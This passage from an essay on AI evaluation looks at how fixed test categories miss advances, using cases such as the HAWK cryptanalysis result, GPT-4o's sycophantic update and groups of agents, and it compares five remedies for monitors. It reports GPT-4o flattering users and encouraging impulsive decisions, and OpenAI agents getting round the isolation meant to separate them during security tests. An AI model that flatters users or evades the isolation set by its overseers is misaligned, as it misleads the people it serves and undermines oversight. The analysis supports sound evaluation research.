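The saving is smaller than it looks because a monitor is trying to find successes, not failures. One failed test is enough to show a software tester that there is a fault. But a model that lacks ability in just one of a task's four domains will fail the task even if it combines two of the others extremely well, so each failure leaves the monitor unsure about up to six pairs. Tasks that require only two domains give a clearer answer, but the monitor then needs 45 of them.

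It makes sense to start with existing test items, since many of them require several abilities. Using demand ratings like those in ADeLe, a monitor could list the pairs of abilities that current tests demand together at a high level, then write new tasks only for the missing pairs that could matter. This doesn't help with a domain that is missing from the list of domains.

### Cryptography, between mathematics and security

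In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems yet.

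Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, had no obvious heading for such a result. It put mathematics in a general chapter on capabilities, along with software engineering and web search. Cybersecurity had its own chapter with three main tests, all about attacking software or solving security puzzles. Both chapters were separate from the evaluations that Anthropic's scaling policy requires.

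One of the three tests, Cybench, does include cryptography, but its puzzles contain deliberately planted weaknesses, as Fluri, Shafran and colleagues note in *CryptanalysisBench* (2026). Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench challenges, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. A coverage table could have listed cryptography as tested, with a perfect score, but the monitor would not have learned whether the model could find an unknown flaw in a real algorithm.

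Anthropic's own researchers still found the advance through open-ended work with the model. The company had also restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, before it announced anything about HAWK, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said this decision did not stem from its scaling policy. The timing of the restriction was partly luck. If the model had been just as good at mathematics but mediocre at attacking software, the April tests would have given Anthropic much less reason to restrict it.

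The case fits three of the four ways, though none perfectly. Cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and signatures, combines mathematics with security, but Anthropic was already alarmed about security. Some of the early signs were probably in mathematics, where few people treat a higher score as a warning. Anthropic links the attack to the abilities that had let models solve open mathematical problems. The attack also came from a group of agents, in which one rejected the key idea too early, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. Because one advance can fit several of the four ways, they are more useful as a checklist than as a taxonomy.

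The next advance in cryptography was more serious. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

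This time there was already a category for the result. The two companies say they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release, and they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. OpenAI published its copy of the statement under "Security", so it classes the result as security rather than mathematics, at least in its announcements. The companies are sensibly withholding their methods, but this means outsiders can't tell whether a fixed test found the weaknesses or whether researchers found them by exploring more freely, as they had been with HAWK.

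### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The update changed the model's propensities rather than its capabilities, making it more likely to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts inside the company talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged it and the company was already studying related problems, such as emotional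 reliance on the model.

Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the release the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

A sycophancy test alone might not have changed that decision. At the time, OpenAI mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track overall progress, not to block releases. It could easily have grouped a poor sycophancy score with those results and not treated it as urgent. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to stop a launch.

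The cause also involved a combination, but of training changes rather than domains. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but this didn't help, because testing a combination reveals a problem only if one of the tests measures it.

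Neither cryptography nor GPT-4o is a clear example of capabilities that were each below an alarm threshold but became dangerous together. Such cases may be rare, and they may also be hard to find in developers' reports because there are few tests for them.

### Groups of agents

A group can succeed where its members nearly always fail. Suppose a job has three steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. Working alone, it finishes the job 0.1% of the time. Now give the same job to 100 agents whose successes are independent:

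| Arrangement | Chance that the job gets done |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1% |
| 100 agents that share nothing | 9.5% |
| 100 agents that share each completed step | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, one success moves all 100 agents to the next step. Real agents of the same type tend to fail in the same places, so the true advantage would be smaller. But a monitor who tested one agent and reported a success rate of 0.1% would badly underestimate the group.

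OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents the company had meant to isolate from each other during cybersecurity tests found ways to share information and coordinate. A team at the company had noticed some of this activity in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July.

Developers have begun to test groups of AI agents. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a heading for work by several agents, which covers teams that someone has set up to work together. Whether agents will cooperate when nobody has asked them to is a propensity, which needs a separate test.

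### Five remedies

Monitors can add a residual category for whatever fits nowhere else, create composite categories, cross two taxonomies in a grid, let people or AI systems explore a model freely, or revise the list after something goes wrong. There doesn't seem to be any study that compares these remedies directly, but the cases above provide some evidence about each. The remedies also differ in which kinds of advance they can catch:

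| Remedy | Several domains combined | No category | Heading not treated as urgent | Group of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual category | If someone notices | If someone notices | No | If someone notices |
| Composite categories | Yes, for the chosen combinations | No | Yes, if linked to a harm | Only if the tests use groups |
| Grid of two taxonomies | Yes, across the two lists | No | Yes, if one list is of harms | Only if a list includes groups |
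| Open-ended probing | Yes | Yes | Yes | If several agents take part |
| Revision after incidents | After the first case | After the first case | After the first case | After the first case |

A residual category is easy to create, but somebody has to notice what belongs in it. Anthropic's April system card introduced a chapter called "Impressions", with striking outputs and anecdotes from staff, because a model's character is hard to capture with formal tests. The September card has no such chapter, which suggests that a category without a score can easily disappear.

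OpenAI's expert testers did much the same job for GPT-4o, and their unease is the best evidence that the approach can work. But OpenAI gave more weight to good results from several tests than to a vague report from a few people. A residual category therefore needs someone with the authority to delay a release while others investigate.

Investigating also takes time, and many reports will turn out to be less dramatic than they seemed. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind.

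**Composite categories** combine domains and have their own tests. DeepMind's framework similarly treats problem solving as a faculty that requires several others. CryptanalysisBench tests mathematics and security together through 191 tasks, most of them taken from the US government's past competitions for new cryptographic standards. An AI agent gets the source code of a scheme and submits a program to break it. The benchmark then reruns the program with fresh random values, so a lucky guess is unlikely to count.

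The results suggest that the category was worth adding. The five models that Fluri and colleagues tested each broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes that people already knew how to break in practice. Each also broke between 6 and 12 of the other 142 at full strength, and two of them independently found what seems to be a new attack on a scheme called SpoC. Most of the harder schemes remain unbroken, so the benchmark should be able to measure further progress for some time.

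However, the benchmark can only score attacks that are fast enough to run. Along with the HAWK attack, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack is still far too slow to carry out, so even a test built for cryptanalysis couldn't have confirmed it automatically. The benchmark also came out only when the HAWK result did. A monitor can't build 191 tasks for each of the 45 possible pairs and 120 triples of categories, so it has to know which combinations matter.

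A grid can help with that choice. Crossing the 14 abilities on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list with the EU Code's four risks gives 56 cells. Testing every cell with 25 items would take 1,400 items, but a group of experts could first go through the cells on paper. For the cell that pairs quantitative reasoning with cyberattacks, they would have to ask what an attacker could do with the help of a brilliant mathematician. Breaking encryption is one of the more obvious answers, though that is easier to say after HAWK. Most of the other cells would probably need no new tests.

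Crossing two lists can also reveal a problem that an average hides. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. This worked only because sycophancy was already on one of the lists. A grid built from OpenAI's April 2025 release tests would have had no row for it.

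Open-ended probing led to the most impressive result, the HAWK attack. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices, which is fairly cheap for such a result. The researcher who worked with the model wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography.

Checking what a probe finds can take longer than running the probe. The HAWK attack was relatively easy to check because researchers could run it. The AES attack took the model about a week to find, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If models keep producing results faster than people can check them, a monitor will again need categories to decide which ones to check first.

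A probe that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. At first, Mythos Preview made no serious attempt to improve on known attacks on AES because it treated the task as impossible. It succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new and difficult. A less persistent tester might have recorded that it couldn't do this. Published accounts mostly describe successes, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how many probes it takes to find something important.

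What a probe finds depends on who runs it. A team of security researchers is likely to find security problems but unlikely to notice that a model flatters people about their relationships. Automated searches could cover more ground at lower cost, though they would have blind spots too. Testers who give a capable system a difficult goal and plenty of freedom also need to contain it, as OpenAI's experience with its agents shows.

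**Revision after incidents** is the easiest remedy to justify, because by then everybody agrees the problem is real. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The drawback is that someone may get hurt first. That risk may be tolerable for a fault a company can reverse in a few days, but not for help with a biological weapon.

Revision can also be slow even after a well-publicized advance. Five weeks after the HAWK announcement, the September system card listed four tests of cyber capability, none specifically about cryptanalysis. Anthropic was quicker to revise a risk rating. Recent incidents in cybersecurity tests led it to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A fixed schedule, such as the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, would at least make someone review the list of tests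 regularly. Each review should include near misses, such as the activity that OpenAI's team noticed in May.

A monitor with a small budget should probably start by drawing up the grid on paper, then build composite tests for the few cells where an advance could do severe damage. It should then reserve part of its budget for probing by people with different backgrounds, because nobody can find what a list omits just by reading the list. A residual category is worth adding only if somebody is responsible for reading the entries.

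Researchers could compare the remedies by testing them on models with deliberately planted traits, as Zeng and colleagues did when they tested EvalTree on artificial weaknesses. They would train one model to have an unusual skill that requires two domains, another to have an unwanted tendency, and a third to behave differently in groups. Several teams would then look for these traits, each with the same budget but a different remedy. The researchers should also include some ordinary models and count false alarms, to discourage teams from flagging every model.
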